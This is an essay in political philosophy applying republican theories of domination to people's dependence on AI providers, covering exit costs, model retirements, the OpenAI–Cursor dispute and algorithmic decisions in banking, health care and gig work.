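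Lovett and Pettit accept that people control the state and that self-restraint doesn't remove domination. But they deny that every group of people who could act together already has the power to do so. Their example is a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Many people live along her route, and any two of them could successfully attack her, though one alone could not. Suppose two of these neighbours would each like to attack her with a partner. They still can't unless each knows what the other wants, each knows that the other knows, and both have an obvious plan, such as a place to wait. Asking is also dangerous, because in a healthy society a man who suggests a mugging to his neighbour will probably end up isolated.

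Lovett and Pettit say that a group has a real power to interfere only if it would meet these conditions as soon as its members wanted to act. They call such a group a capable team. The neighbours might become a capable team but aren't one yet. The hostile café customers in Pettit's example are one if each knows that the rest would join in. Simpson's three masters may or may not be one, since he doesn't say what they know about one another.

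This seems right about the jogger, but it has a drawback in the case of the slave. If the three kind masters don't yet form a capable team, Lovett and Pettit have to say that the masters don't dominate him, even though one act of defiance might unite them. Lovett and Pettit admit that he may have good reason to fear and flatter the masters. But they attribute his fear to the probability that the masters will form a team that could interfere, and say that the eyeball test concerns only fear of a power that someone already has. So a reason to flatter the powerful is no longer sure evidence of domination, and for groups that have not yet formed, the republican concern becomes one about probability, much as Carter and Kramer argue.

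The reply also has to show that the people can check the government without being able to turn on an individual. Lovett and Pettit argue that citizens can form a capable team against a government if everyone knows that those who protest against abuses will have the backing of many others. This may not be true where the authorities frighten people, or where people have stopped caring about politics. Pettit has since distinguished collective bodies that can make new plans from those that can only follow existing ones. A local council can work out what to do about almost any danger to the public, while the lifesavers it hires have plans only for a few emergencies, such as a swimmer caught in a current. Pettit thinks the people are like the lifesavers, because they have established ways to vote, protest and take the government to court, but none to gang up on one citizen.

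That is a good answer for a citizen picked at random, but a weaker one for a member of a hated minority. An election gives the majority a ready plan for choosing a government, and they can choose one that has promised to persecute that minority. Constitutional rights may stop that government, but Pettit relies on the people to uphold the constitution. He accepts that they might use their democratic plans to change it by unconstitutional means, as he thinks Americans did in 1787, but says this is a power they might acquire rather than one they already have. *Freedom and Trust* (2019), a rejoinder to Lovett and Pettit, continued Simpson's side of the argument in the journal that had printed it in 2017.

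The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a professor facing a class with a homeless person who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet. The students could drive the professor out if they all tried, but a student who charged at the lectern could not expect the others to follow. A diner who told the homeless person to leave could expect support from the other diners and the staff. Lovett calls a group like the one in the restaurant a latent team, meaning one that has solved its coordination problem, or is about to, before anyone acts. The encyclopedia points out that the professor has some social standing and the homeless person has almost none. This suggests that social standing helps determine who is exposed to a group's power, and Kolodny thinks standing should have been our concern from the start.

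### Domination everywhere

Kolodny set out his criticism in a 2019 chapter, "Being Under the Power of Others", and in his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*. As Pettit reconstructs it, the argument combines two republican claims. One is that any kind of will can dominate, including the will of a company, a state or a group. The other is that someone is dominated as soon as another will can encroach on them, however firmly it is disposed not to. Kolodny thinks it quite plausible that you would be encroached on if every other will, individual or collective, decided to do it. The state can't rescue you, because it is also a will that could encroach. Nor can a body that checks the state, because it could lift the check and let the state encroach. The argument concludes that domination is everywhere and inescapable.

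Kolodny takes this as evidence that republicans have misunderstood what is wrong with slavery. He thinks the real complaint is about subordination, or standing below another natural person in a social hierarchy. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), he calls concern about domination an "unstable amalgam" of two separate concerns, one about protection from invasion and the other about social hierarchy.

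In Kolodny's theory, one person can be another's inferior in several ways. The superior may have more power over the inferior, as a master has over a slave. The superior may also have more power over third parties, or enjoy more respect without having earned it. Kolodny imagines a society without taxis in which drivers sometimes pick up hitchhikers but, out of prejudice, never Black ones. Refusing someone a lift doesn't interfere with their choices, but it leaves white people better placed than Black people. He also imagines a law that punishes attacks on white people more severely than attacks on Black people, although both punishments deter attackers equally well. Nobody is less safe as a result, but the law treats Black people as worth less.

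These cases are convincing examples of inferiority, but they don't rule out domination as a separate wrong, and Pettit makes this point about slavery. Slavery is wrong in so many ways that both sides can use it as their main example without misreading it.

Kolodny lists factors that temper an inequality of power, making it less bad or not bad at all. The inequality may last only a short time, or apply only in certain settings or to a few matters. The person with less power may be able to leave easily. The relationship may be governed by rules that treat both people as equals, or the two may have a deeper relationship as equals. A referee in an amateur football match illustrates all of these factors. He can send a player off, but his power lasts ninety minutes and covers only the game. A player can walk away, the rules are the same for everyone, and afterwards they may all go for a drink as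 equals. None of these factors tempers a master's power over a bonded labourer.

A state has few of them either, since its power is lasting and extensive and almost nobody can leave the jurisdiction of every state. Kolodny thinks the state itself can't be anyone's superior, because ranking a person below an institution is a category mistake. But officials are people, so they could be superiors. He therefore adds that officials are not superiors if they use their power only for impersonal reasons, are subject to the same rules as everyone else, and are accountable to citizens who have equal opportunities to influence them.

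### Possible for an agent, and possible that there might be one

In reply to the claim that domination is everywhere, Pettit distinguishes two uses of "possible". It may be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with someone if it decides to, and only this is domination. Or it may be possible *that* an agent with such a power will come to exist, or that an existing agent will acquire it. This second kind is a possibility of becoming dominated, and people should worry about it in proportion to how likely it is.

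Birch can close the translation bureau's account today. Birch's rivals might one day merge and agree to refuse the bureau's business, but no agent can do this yet. Kolodny asks what would happen if every other will turned against you, which treats these cases alike because it includes collective wills that nobody has formed. For the same reason, Pettit rejects Kolodny's complaint that republicans worry about what happens in imaginary worlds. Birch has its power now, even though we describe that power by saying what would happen if Birch changed its mind.

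Pettit also rejects the argument about lifting the check on the state. Drivers can jointly avoid collisions because each expects the others to follow the rules of the road. That doesn't mean they can jointly decide to abandon those rules, because they have no shared plan for doing so. Similarly, citizens who can act together to restrain a government may have no way to act together to lift that restraint.

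Lovett and Pettit require that the members of a group know about their joint power, which stops a crowd of strangers from counting as a master. According to Pettit, Kolodny replies that a group is likely to discover its power and that ignorance is hardly an external constraint. The second reply seems stronger, because republicans insist that only an external constraint can make people free. They deny that a master's kindness frees his slaves, so it is natural to ask why a crowd's ignorance should free anyone.

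Pettit dismisses this point as irrelevant without saying much about why. He could reply that a kind master has power and chooses not to use it, while people who don't know they could act together lack the power. They are like someone who doesn't know the combination to a safe, who is physically able to dial the right numbers but can't open the safe at will. This reply works well when the missing knowledge would be hard to get. It is less convincing when the group could gain that knowledge, and with it the power, from a single conversation, as Simpson's three masters could.

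Pettit has a good answer to the charge that domination is everywhere. The mere fact that other people could join forces doesn't make anyone unfree, though republicans still need to say how close a group must be to acting before it counts as having a power. Companies can't rely on this answer, because a provider already exists, has managers who can make decisions for it, and usually knows that it can close accounts.

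The exchange doesn't settle whether domination or inferiority is the better complaint. Pettit tests Kolodny's theory on Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Law and custom give Torvald power over Nora. Pettit says that power subordinates only when the people involved respond to it in certain ways, as when the stronger person uses it or welcomes having it, or the weaker person submits to it. If subordination were the whole problem, he says, Torvald could solve it by being entirely well disposed towards Nora. Nora could also solve it by becoming indifferent or defiant, and she might even be to blame if she didn't. Republicans would want to change the law whatever the two of them felt.

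The criticism is fair to a point, but Pettit overstates what Torvald's goodwill would achieve. By Pettit's own account of Kolodny's theory, feeling grateful to someone for not using their power is a form of submission. If Nora is thankful that her husband is so kind, she is still his inferior, and he can't remove her gratitude by being kinder. Kolodny's theory has more trouble if Nora isn't grateful because she doesn't know that the law gives her husband power. Republicans can say that she is unfree even before she finds out.

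The theories also disagree about who can wrong the translation bureau's staff. Kolodny holds that only natural individuals can be superior or inferior to one another, so neither Birch nor an AI system that no human controls could be anyone's superior. The staff might still be the inferiors of the people who own or run Birch, especially if leaving would be expensive. They could also complain if the company invaded their rights or left them worse off than it should. But if Birch treated them well and none of its managers was their superior, Kolodny would see nothing wrong in the company's power over them, whereas a republican would still ask what prevented Birch from closing the account.

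## When relying on a firm's AI puts users in its power

The translation bureau could protect itself against Birch by being ready to leave. Some republicans think customers are free in their dealings with a firm if they really can leave easily. Others think this misses the main problem. Both sides can agree that needing a product does not by itself put anyone in another's power, because almost everyone needs things that other people make.

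### Dependence without a master

Pettit makes this point by preferring the word "independency" to Skinner's "independence" when describing freedom. He thinks "independence" suggests complete self-sufficiency, which nobody has. Independency means only that a person doesn't depend on another's will. Adam Smith saw a similar difference in the commerce of his day. In a passage that the political scientist Robert Taylor quotes in *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013), Smith wrote that a tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers owes something to all of them but is not "absolutely dependent" on any one.

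Suppose a freelance translator has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on a computer in her office. She depends on it so heavily that if the computer fails on a Friday, she will miss Monday's deadline. She needed a developer to train the model and a manufacturer to make the chips, but the developer can't make her copy worse because she wrote a rude review, and the manufacturer can't take the chips back. She still needs electricity, and the supplier could cut her off, though in many countries the law limits when it can do so. Otherwise, bad luck could interrupt her work, but she doesn't need anyone's permission to continue it.

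The developer might have trained the model to favour certain opinions before releasing it. That would be a kind of misrepresentation, and the user might never discover it. But the developer can't later adjust the bias in her copy in response to anything she does, so the developer has no continuing power over her.

### What it costs to leave

Now suppose the translator uses a hosted model instead. Moving to another provider would cost her €1,200 at once, mostly for rebuilding her glossaries and instructions, and then €100 a month for a year while she works more slowly with an unfamiliar model. Her exit cost is therefore:

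€1,200 + (12 × €100) = €2,400

The provider can impose losses of up to €2,400 on her before she would do better to leave, even if its competitors would treat her properly. For example, she does better to stay if she faces a loss of €1,800, but to leave if she faces one of €3,000. Closing her account would also cost her about €2,400, provided she had time to arrange the move, so threatening to close it is roughly equivalent to threatening her with a loss of that size.

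How quickly a loss reaches that level depends on its size. If the provider raises its price by €150 a month, the extra cost reaches €2,400 after 16 months, so moving makes sense only if she expects to need such a service for longer than that. A rise of €50 a month would take four years to reach the same total.

Over the years, the provider can take more from her than the €2,400 it would cost her to leave. Suppose an unexpected change costs her €2,000, and a year later another costs her €2,000 more. Each time, the money is already gone when she decides whether to leave, so only the prospect of further losses gives her a reason to go. She may reasonably stay both times and lose €4,000 in all. A single loss can also exceed her exit cost if it comes without warning. A provider that leaked her clients' confidential drafts, for example, could ruin her before she had a chance to leave.

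Exit also protects her only against changes she notices. Suppose the provider starts answering her requests with a cheaper model without telling her, and she spends five extra hours a month correcting its drafts. If her time is worth €40 an hour, she loses €200 a month, or €7,200 over three years, which is three times her exit cost. She would leave if she knew, but the drafts still read well, and she may think her clients have started sending harder texts.

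Leaving doesn't help, either, if every provider imposes the same terms. Her gain from moving is the loss she avoids at the old provider, minus both the loss she suffers at the new one and her exit cost. If all providers raise their prices by €300 a month, the two losses cancel out, and she would pay €2,400 to leave and gain nothing.

For republicans, it matters how firms came to offer the same terms. Taylor mentions hospitals that collude over nurses' pay and call it "wage standardization", and he quotes Pettit on nineteenth-century employers who could together blacklist anyone who displeased them. Such employers know what the others will do, so they are a capable team in Lovett and Pettit's sense and can dominate people jointly. AI providers that secretly agreed on prices would also be such a team. If each provider raised its prices only because electricity had become more expensive, the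 translator would pay as much as she would under collusion, but the providers would not have used joint power over her.

### Withdrawing, replacing and misrepresenting options

Pettit says that freedom requires that no doorkeeper can close a door, jam it or conceal it "more or less without cost", in a line quoted in *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025), an article on AI and republican liberty. Closing a door means removing an option, jamming it means replacing the option with a more burdensome one, and concealing it means misrepresenting the option. AI providers regularly do things that at least resemble the first two.

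When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many users complained that OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days, though it later retired it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports a backlash against that retirement and another against the announcement that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December 2026. One user was cancelling a subscription because the newer models were "not even close", and another called GPT-5.6 the only model usable for cybersecurity research. A few posts on X and Reddit can't show how many people agree, but they show that some customers had come to rely on a particular model, not just on having a chatbot.

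OpenAI says it generally retires models two generations back to free computing power for newer ones. This rule makes retirements fairly predictable, which would be in the company's favour on Lovett's early account, but it doesn't give users any control over the rule itself.

Whether OpenAI interferes with users by retiring a model depends on the baseline for judging if their choices have become worse. Pettit says, in a 1996 essay that Taylor quotes, that context fixes this baseline. A defender of OpenAI could say that the company interferes with nobody, just as a baker interferes with nobody by no longer making rye bread. A person who first opens ChatGPT in January does lose nothing because GPT-5.6 has gone. But someone who built a business on a model that OpenAI sold for that purpose can more plausibly say that the model was part of her situation. Even then, if the company only wants to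 free computing power, the harm to her is a side effect, and may not be intentional enough to count as interference. However, a firm that can withdraw a service for a good reason can usually also withdraw it to punish a customer.

Companies that build software on these models face the same problem in a more orderly form. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave these customers six months' notice of the shutdown. Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own examples, stop working on the same day, so the work of making them adds to the exit cost. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for the text a customer sends and two and a half times as much for the text it receives.

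Providers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the prices TecAdmin lists, a business that sent GPT-5 mini a billion tokens a month and received 100 million would pay $450. The recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, would cost it $1,500, while the smaller GPT-6 Luna would cost $150 if the business found it good enough. The shutdown therefore takes GPT-5 mini away and raises costs for customers who need Terra's quality, while the rest may end up better off.

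According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), from 1 December 2026 Google redirects requests for two older Gemini models it is retiring to newer ones. The customer's software keeps running, but its answers, speed and cost change. Google announces this on a public page, so it isn't deceiving anyone, but customers get no error message and may not notice the change if they don't read the page. OpenAI's shutdowns are more disruptive but much easier to notice.

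A provider could also replace models without announcing it, or slant their answers. Such conduct is the hardest to document because it works best when nobody notices.

| What the provider does | Kind of interference | Whether the threat of leaving restrains it |
|---|---|---|
| Closes an account or withdraws a service | Removal | Yes, above the exit cost |
| Raises a price | Replacement | Yes, above the exit cost, if others charge less |
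| Sends requests to a different model | Replacement, and misrepresentation if it hides the change | Only if users notice |
| Secretly slants answers | Misrepresentation | Hardly at all |
| Threatens a customer with removal or a higher price | Threat | Yes, but the threat is stronger the more leaving costs |

### OpenAI and Cursor

The dispute over Cursor shows how one person can depend on several firms at once. Cursor is an editor that programmers use to write software with the help of AI models from several providers. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end the contract under which it supplied Cursor with models. It proposed to shut off access on 12 November and said it would give Cursor no new models before then.

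OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract limited OpenAI somewhat, since it could cancel only within a certain period after Cursor changed hands. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for. Still, it made the decision itself, rather than on a government's orders.

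Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. The market analysts IDC (2026) pointed out that withdrawing would strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. So OpenAI had a commercial motive as well as its stated one, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. Republican theorists don't need to know, because they ask what could have stopped OpenAI if its motive had been bad.

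The programmers using Cursor had several ways around the planned shutoff. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), they could pay OpenAI directly and connect their own accounts to the editor, although this would not restore autocomplete, background agents or several other features. They could also install OpenAI's coding extension, or use Anthropic's Claude or another model. Truell said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Switching must have been easy for most of these programmers, but it would have been harder for someone whose daily work relied on OpenAI's models running inside Cursor's background agents.

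In the end OpenAI didn't cut anyone off. It extended the deadline when it arrived on 12 November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the editor Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement widens access to OpenAI's Astra models and strengthens protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their output. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) adds that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

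A credible threat to withdraw a service counts as interference on Pettit's list, and OpenAI got better terms after giving notice, though that doesn't prove it meant the notice as a threat. SpaceX is hard to see as a victim of domination, because it was a strong opponent with a product to sell and other suppliers to turn to. OpenAI wrote that its decision would affect developers most, yet they weren't parties to either contract. For just over three months, their ability to keep working the same way depended on negotiations between two companies that had no duty to consult them. The outcome was lucky for the developers, but their protection came mainly from the alternatives they had.

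### Whether competition makes people free

Taylor argues that republicans should celebrate competitive markets for the same reason they insist on the rule of law: both protect people from arbitrary interference. He starts from the opposite case, a town with a single employer. The Anaconda copper company came close to this in Butte, Montana. Such an employer can pay workers less than they add to its revenue. It can pay some groups less than others, or pay more than it has to as a kind of charity. It can also abuse its workers, because they have nobody else to work for.

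Each of these powers shrinks when other employers compete for the same workers. If a worker can get an equally good job tomorrow, an employer who mistreats her loses her. Taylor thinks competition restrains economic power and, at the limit, eliminates it. The translator's position would be similar if her exit cost fell to zero. A provider that closed her account would take away one means of doing her work, but she would still have the option of doing it with AI because she could switch to another provider immediately.

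Taylor accepts, as many republicans would not, that workers whom an employer can dismiss without cause are not necessarily dominated, so long as employers don't collude and workers can afford to leave. If he is right, we need to know what other jobs a worker could get before we can tell whether an employer who could sack her for criticising the government dominates her.

Taylor wants the state to intervene in markets through generous welfare benefits and retraining, as in the Nordic countries, and through strict laws against monopolies and cartels. He objects to balancing strong employers' associations with strong unions, because this relies on both sides using their power with restraint. In his later book *Exit Left*, Taylor applies the same thinking to abusive spouses and corrupt politicians, and argues for giving people the information and money they need to get away from them.

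Gourevitch's *Labor Republicanism and the Transformation of Work* (2013) defends a more radical tradition, drawing on American labour reformers of the late nineteenth century, mainly around the Knights of Labor, the first major national labour organisation in the United States. Their aim, as quoted in New Socialist's *Freedom Yet to Come*, was "to abolish as rapidly as possible, the wage system" and replace it with co-operation. Gourevitch disagrees with present-day republicans who think a basic income would be enough because it would let workers leave a bad employer. The labour republicans wanted workers to control the workplace and its productive assets.

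They complained of what Gourevitch calls structural domination. Workers could leave any particular employer, but because they owned no workshops or machines, they had to work for some employer. Being able to choose among employers therefore did not make them free, since whichever one they chose would be their master. Taylor asks whether people can leave a particular firm, but if Gourevitch is right, we need to ask whether they can do without all such firms.

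Bryan, in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, wants to defend a version of this argument but thinks two of its main parts remain unclear: the claim that workers have "no reasonable alternative" to selling their labour to capitalists, and how exposure to possible interference bears on such cases. Both difficulties arise for the translator. She could work without AI, as translators used to, but perhaps not at the prices her clients now expect, and whether that counts as a reasonable alternative is debatable. It is also unclear who would be dominating her if she could easily leave each provider and the providers didn't act together.

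The translator is also a customer, not an employee, so the provider doesn't set her hours or supervise her work. But the point about property still applies, because a firm owns the model that has become a tool of her trade. If she ran her own copy, she would resemble the small farmers and artisans whose protests gave rise to the labour republican movement, though not yet the members of a co-operative.

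### How easily users can leave today

People do move between consumer chatbots. *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* (2026) cites figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower that put ChatGPT's market share at 46.4% in May 2026, down from over 50% in January. Google's Gemini had 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude 10.3%. It also mentions a spike in uninstalls after OpenAI made a deal with the US Defense Department in February. Taylor would find this encouraging. But these three companies still had about 84% of the market, and deleting a phone app is a poor guide to what a company faces when it has to rebuild its software. An employee whose firm chose the model may not be able to switch at all.

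Heavier users find it harder to switch because of what they have built around a model. In *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, the newsletter Popular AI (2026) lists a programmer's prompts, project rules, tools, tests, memory and agent workflows as things that may work only with one provider through one platform. None of these is hard to move on its own, and a careful programmer can keep most of them portable. But people usually find out how portable their work is only when they try to move it.

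Some terms are common to the whole market. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all retire their hosted models, usually with some notice, so switching between them only exchanges one retirement schedule for another. The firms needn't have colluded, since old models take up computing power that each would rather use for new ones. A customer who wants a model that will still be available in five years can't get one by choosing carefully among these three, so on this point the facts fit Gourevitch better than Taylor.

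She can get it by running an open-weight model, since, as TecAdmin points out, an open model on one's own server never gets retired. Whether this is a reasonable alternative depends on how much worse the open models are. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they lagged about four months behind the best models. A model four months behind is probably good enough for most translation, but a security researcher might lose work during those months to competitors who have the newest model.

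A short lag also helps people who never download anything. If the hosted providers all raised their prices together, they would lose the customers who could manage with a slightly older model on their own or rented machines. This limits the providers even if they don't compete with each other. But the limit lasts only as long as some developers keep releasing good models for download, and nothing obliges them to. It is also weaker for people who can't afford the hardware or don't know how to use it.

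Taylor seems broadly right about people who use a chatbot casually and can see what it does. Gourevitch has the better case when a person's living depends on access to a leading model and all providers offer similar terms. Neither exit nor ownership does much to protect people who don't know that anything is wrong.

### Political speech and hidden influence

In *Digital Domination*, an article with the same main title as Hamilton's, the political theorist Uğur Aytac (2022) argues that social media companies hold a kind of power over people as citizens that is neither private nor public domination in the usual sense. He classifies domination by the choices it affects, not by who has the power. A husband who controls his wife's domestic life dominates her privately, but if he can also curb her political rights, he dominates her as a citizen. Aytac uses the term "quasi-public domination" for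 a private party's power over people's choices as citizens.

Aytac thinks social media companies have such power in two ways. They can remove political speech, largely at their discretion and with little transparency. They can also use algorithms to decide which posts people see. Algorithms that maximise engagement often show people more posts from those who already agree with them. He thinks this polarises users and makes it harder to reason with opponents, even without censorship. The first claim depends mainly on what companies can do, while the second also depends on how strongly feeds affect people's behaviour, which is harder to establish.

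Aytac distinguishes a platform's power over political speech from lobbying by comparing each to a way of gaining influence over a slave. A private party might persuade the master to narrow the slave's choices, or it might acquire the capacity to torture the slave directly and so become a second master. Aytac likens lobbying to the first case and the platform's power to the second. The distinction matters because Pettit relies on citizens to notice and contest what their government does. A company that can hinder them weakens people's protection against every other kind of domination.

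Chatbot providers have less power to silence people than social networks do. Someone who leaves a social network loses the audience there, and no competitor can give it back. If a chatbot refuses to draft a letter to a member of parliament, the citizen can use another chatbot or write the letter herself. Aytac's point about visibility applies better to chatbots. When someone asks a chatbot what is wrong with a proposed law, the provider can influence which objections they hear, and they may not look for others.

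Hamilton develops the worry about hidden influence. He thinks the algorithms behind advertising and social media shape what people do and think for the benefit of the companies that make them, while users have almost no way to hold those companies to account. States also find it difficult to hold them to account on users' behalf, because the companies operate across borders and change their products quickly. In one of his examples, a man shopping online for an engagement ring has to use a private browser window, because otherwise ads for rings might appear on other devices and spoil the surprise for his partner.

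The ring example is less convincing than the general worry. Hamilton compares people who adapt their behaviour to algorithms with a slave who adapts his to his master's wishes. But the advertiser doesn't want to prevent the surprise. Hamilton says that a passenger who unknowingly takes someone's favourite seat on the Metro does that person no injustice, because the interference is accidental, and any interference from the ring advertisements looks accidental too. An advertisement that openly offers the buyer a cheaper ring doesn't interfere with his choice, because he can refuse the offer.

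A better example would be a hosted chatbot that recommends rings without disclosing that its provider earns a commission on some of them. The man would receive a single confident answer, with no competing advertisements to make him suspicious, and the provider would have deliberately misrepresented his options. It could do this to some customers and not others. If no auditor or court could find out, the provider would have an uncontrolled power to misrepresent the options of everyone who trusts its advice, even if it never took a commission.

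### Consent, reputation and basic liberties

Providers can point out that their users agreed to the terms, but republicans have never thought that this settles the matter, because people can agree to put themselves in someone's power. Gourevitch quotes Cicero's disdainful remark that for hired labourers "the very wage is a contract to servitude". Aytac denies that social media companies are merely service providers with freely consenting customers. Consent counts for more when a customer can negotiate, as Cursor could, or can later withdraw it at little cost. If the translator can leave next week at no cost, she accepts the terms by staying, but if leaving would cost her €2,400, her original click shows little about what she would accept now. The objection is therefore stronger the more easily the customer can leave, and it has little force when she didn't know what she was agreeing to.

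Firms also care about their reputation, but this restrains them unevenly. OpenAI restored GPT-4o when enough users complained, then retired it later despite another backlash. Such complaints work when many people suffer the same visible loss at the same time. They don't help a single customer whose account a provider closes by mistake or out of spite, and nobody complains about a slanted answer they haven't noticed. The pressure on a firm is strongest where users can already protect themselves fairly well by leaving.

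The remaining objection is that chatbots affect no basic liberty, which is true for many uses. A person who loved GPT-5.6's poems loses something when OpenAI withdraws the model, but is still a free person. Republicans who denied this would again have to count trivial kinds of dependence as domination. Using a particular company's product is not itself a basic liberty, any more than using a particular brand of pen is.

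But people increasingly use AI to exercise basic liberties, such as communicating with others and making contracts. The provider's power over them depends on whether they could still do these things well enough if it turned against them. The translator could lose a large part of her income. Someone who can't read the local language well may use a chatbot to deal with a landlord, a school and a doctor, and may have no other help at short notice. The provider has much more power over this person than over a customer who asks for recipes, even though both pay the same subscription and accepted the same terms.

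## People judged or managed by AI they did not choose

The translator chose her provider, even if leaving later became expensive, but a woman whose bank uses a model to score loan applications didn't choose the model. She may not know it exists, she has no contract with the company that built it, and she can't escape it by cancelling a subscription. Threatening to leave the bank helps her only if another bank would judge her differently.

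### How the power reaches a person

Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a philosophy dissertation from Delft, distinguishes the people who develop an AI system from the organisation that uses it and the people it judges. She takes her account of power from the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi. On this account, if one person needs another to act in order to reach a goal, the other has power over whether she reaches it. For example, a bank has power over a loan applicant because she needs it to approve her loan. The developers of the AI system share in the bank's power because they chose the data and decided what error rate was acceptable.

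Dependence of this kind existed when bank managers read applications themselves, and it isn't yet domination. The applicant is dominated by whoever could turn her down at will. Usually that is the bank, which sets the score an applicant needs and can still lend to someone who falls below it. The AI's developer rarely knows that she has applied.

But a developer becomes more important when many organisations use its model. Suppose each of five banks wrongly rejects one in five sound applicants. If the banks make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject the same sound applicant is

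0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

or about one in 3,000. If all five use the same model with the same pass mark, they make the same mistakes, and the chance is one in five. Trying another bank is then useless, and the developer's choices affect the applicant more than any single bank's do.

Patients are often further from the decision. Maas mentions software that was meant to predict how much health care people needed but gave Black patients scores that were too low. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented the problem in 2019 and traced it to the developer's choice to predict the cost of care instead of illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software rated them as healthier. Probably nobody intended this, so it may not count as interference on Pettit's definition. Still, a hospital or developer that wanted to deny people care could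 have done it the same way, and few patients would have noticed.

| Person judged | Who acts on the result | What the developer decides | Where else the person can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicant | The bank | Which data count, and how many errors are acceptable | Another bank, if it uses a different model |
| Patient | The hospital or doctor | What the score measures | Another hospital, if she finds out about the score |
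| Benefit claimant | An official at a public agency | What makes a claim look risky | Only a court or complaints body |
| Driver or courier | The platform company, often also the developer | How the app assigns work and sets pay | Another platform, usually without the ratings earned on the first |

### Maas's argument

Most republican writing about technology has dealt with online platforms. Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, extends it to AI in health care, finance, the courts and public administration, which people can't simply stop using. Her argument has six steps:

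1. Someone is dominated if another agent has a power to interfere in her choices that she doesn't control.
2. In a just society, everyone can exercise the basic liberties equally.
3. People need hospitals, banks, courts and public offices in order to exercise them. Someone who doesn't get treatment, for example, may be unable to work.
4. These institutions increasingly rely on AI, so people depend on the AI systems and on those who develop and use them.
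5. The people affected can't effectively hold anyone to account for what the systems do.
6. So they are subject to an uncontrolled power over their basic liberties, which is domination.

The fifth step is the most controversial. Maas points out that even developers often can't explain how a model reached a particular result. She adds that an explanation wouldn't be enough, because a dictator could explain exactly when and why he will interfere and still be a dictator. Consulting the public isn't enough either, as long as developers choose whom to invite and which suggestions to follow. In her view, only law made by a democratically legitimate body, together with the active involvement of citizens, can force developers to serve the people affected.

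She thinks the European Union's AI Act falls short of this because it lets companies decide when to involve outsiders and relies on technical standards that industry employees help to write. But she wrote before the Act took effect, and some of the institutions she discusses were already under legal control. In many countries, a bank that discriminates by race breaks the law whether a manager or a model makes the decision. The fifth step is therefore probably true of only some systems.

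In the dissertation, Maas describes three ways developers come to dominate people. Some of these people are affected directly, like the loan applicant, and others indirectly, like the family that would have lived in the house she wanted to buy.

Developers and the organisations that use their systems decide what a system should do and whether to release it, while applicants judged by the system have no say in either decision.

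A model's opacity can also contribute to domination, mainly by protecting whoever already has power from challenge. If nobody can reconstruct why the model rejected the applicant, she doesn't know what to challenge, and each of the people involved can blame someone else. But opacity doesn't give the model's developers any extra ability to reject people at will, and it may leave them with less control.

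Finally, laws and economic arrangements strengthen developers and weaken everyone else. The 2024 paper attributes domination to wider social structures, "particularly various legal limitations", and the dissertation explains how these work. Companies can usually release a new technology unless someone shows that it is illegal or unreasonably dangerous. This is hard to show before an AI system is released, because nobody yet knows what the harms will be. It is also hard to show afterwards, because discrimination may appear only in statistics about thousands of decisions, and a single applicant can't tell whether the model discriminated against her or made an ordinary mistake. New medicines and cars face much stricter rules, so Maas doesn't think their makers dominate people in this way.

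She accepts that AI often worsens the existing domination of women, immigrants and ethnic minorities, but she thinks this can't be the full explanation, because ChatGPT also disrupted the work of teachers and scriptwriters who belong to no disadvantaged group. She concludes from her own explanation that everyone in a digital society is dominated, even people no such system has judged yet, because someone could release another unregulated invention at any time.

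That claim goes too far under Pettit's distinction between being dominated and being at risk of domination. The bank can reject the applicant today, but a company that hasn't yet built its product has no such power over her. The risk is a good reason to regulate early, but the argument is strongest for people who already need something from an institution that uses AI.

### Drivers and couriers

Drivers and couriers who work through apps are judged and managed every day by AI they did not choose. Muldoon and Raekstad (2022) argue in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* that software strengthens powers that owners and managers have long held over workers. These are the powers to control what workers know, decide who does which task and how, and assess workers to reward or punish them. They call the domination algorithmic when an algorithm directly determines how such a power operates,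 so that it can send a worker an order without a human manager having to interpret or approve it.

Companies can use an app to hide information that workers need. In 2016, Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark described Uber drivers who could see a passenger's average rating but not the destination when deciding whether to accept a trip. A driver was free to take the trip, but might find out too late that it was short and ended somewhere with no new passengers.

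Pay can change from minute to minute. Muldoon and Raekstad count this as interference, because the company replaces one option with a less attractive one and the worker can't control or contest the change. A driver who refuses too many trips may also face a review or lose his account, and attaching a penalty to refusal is interference even on a strict reading of Pettit's list. The company could reply that it only makes offers, which drivers are free to refuse, but that reply would have some force only if refusing carried no penalty.

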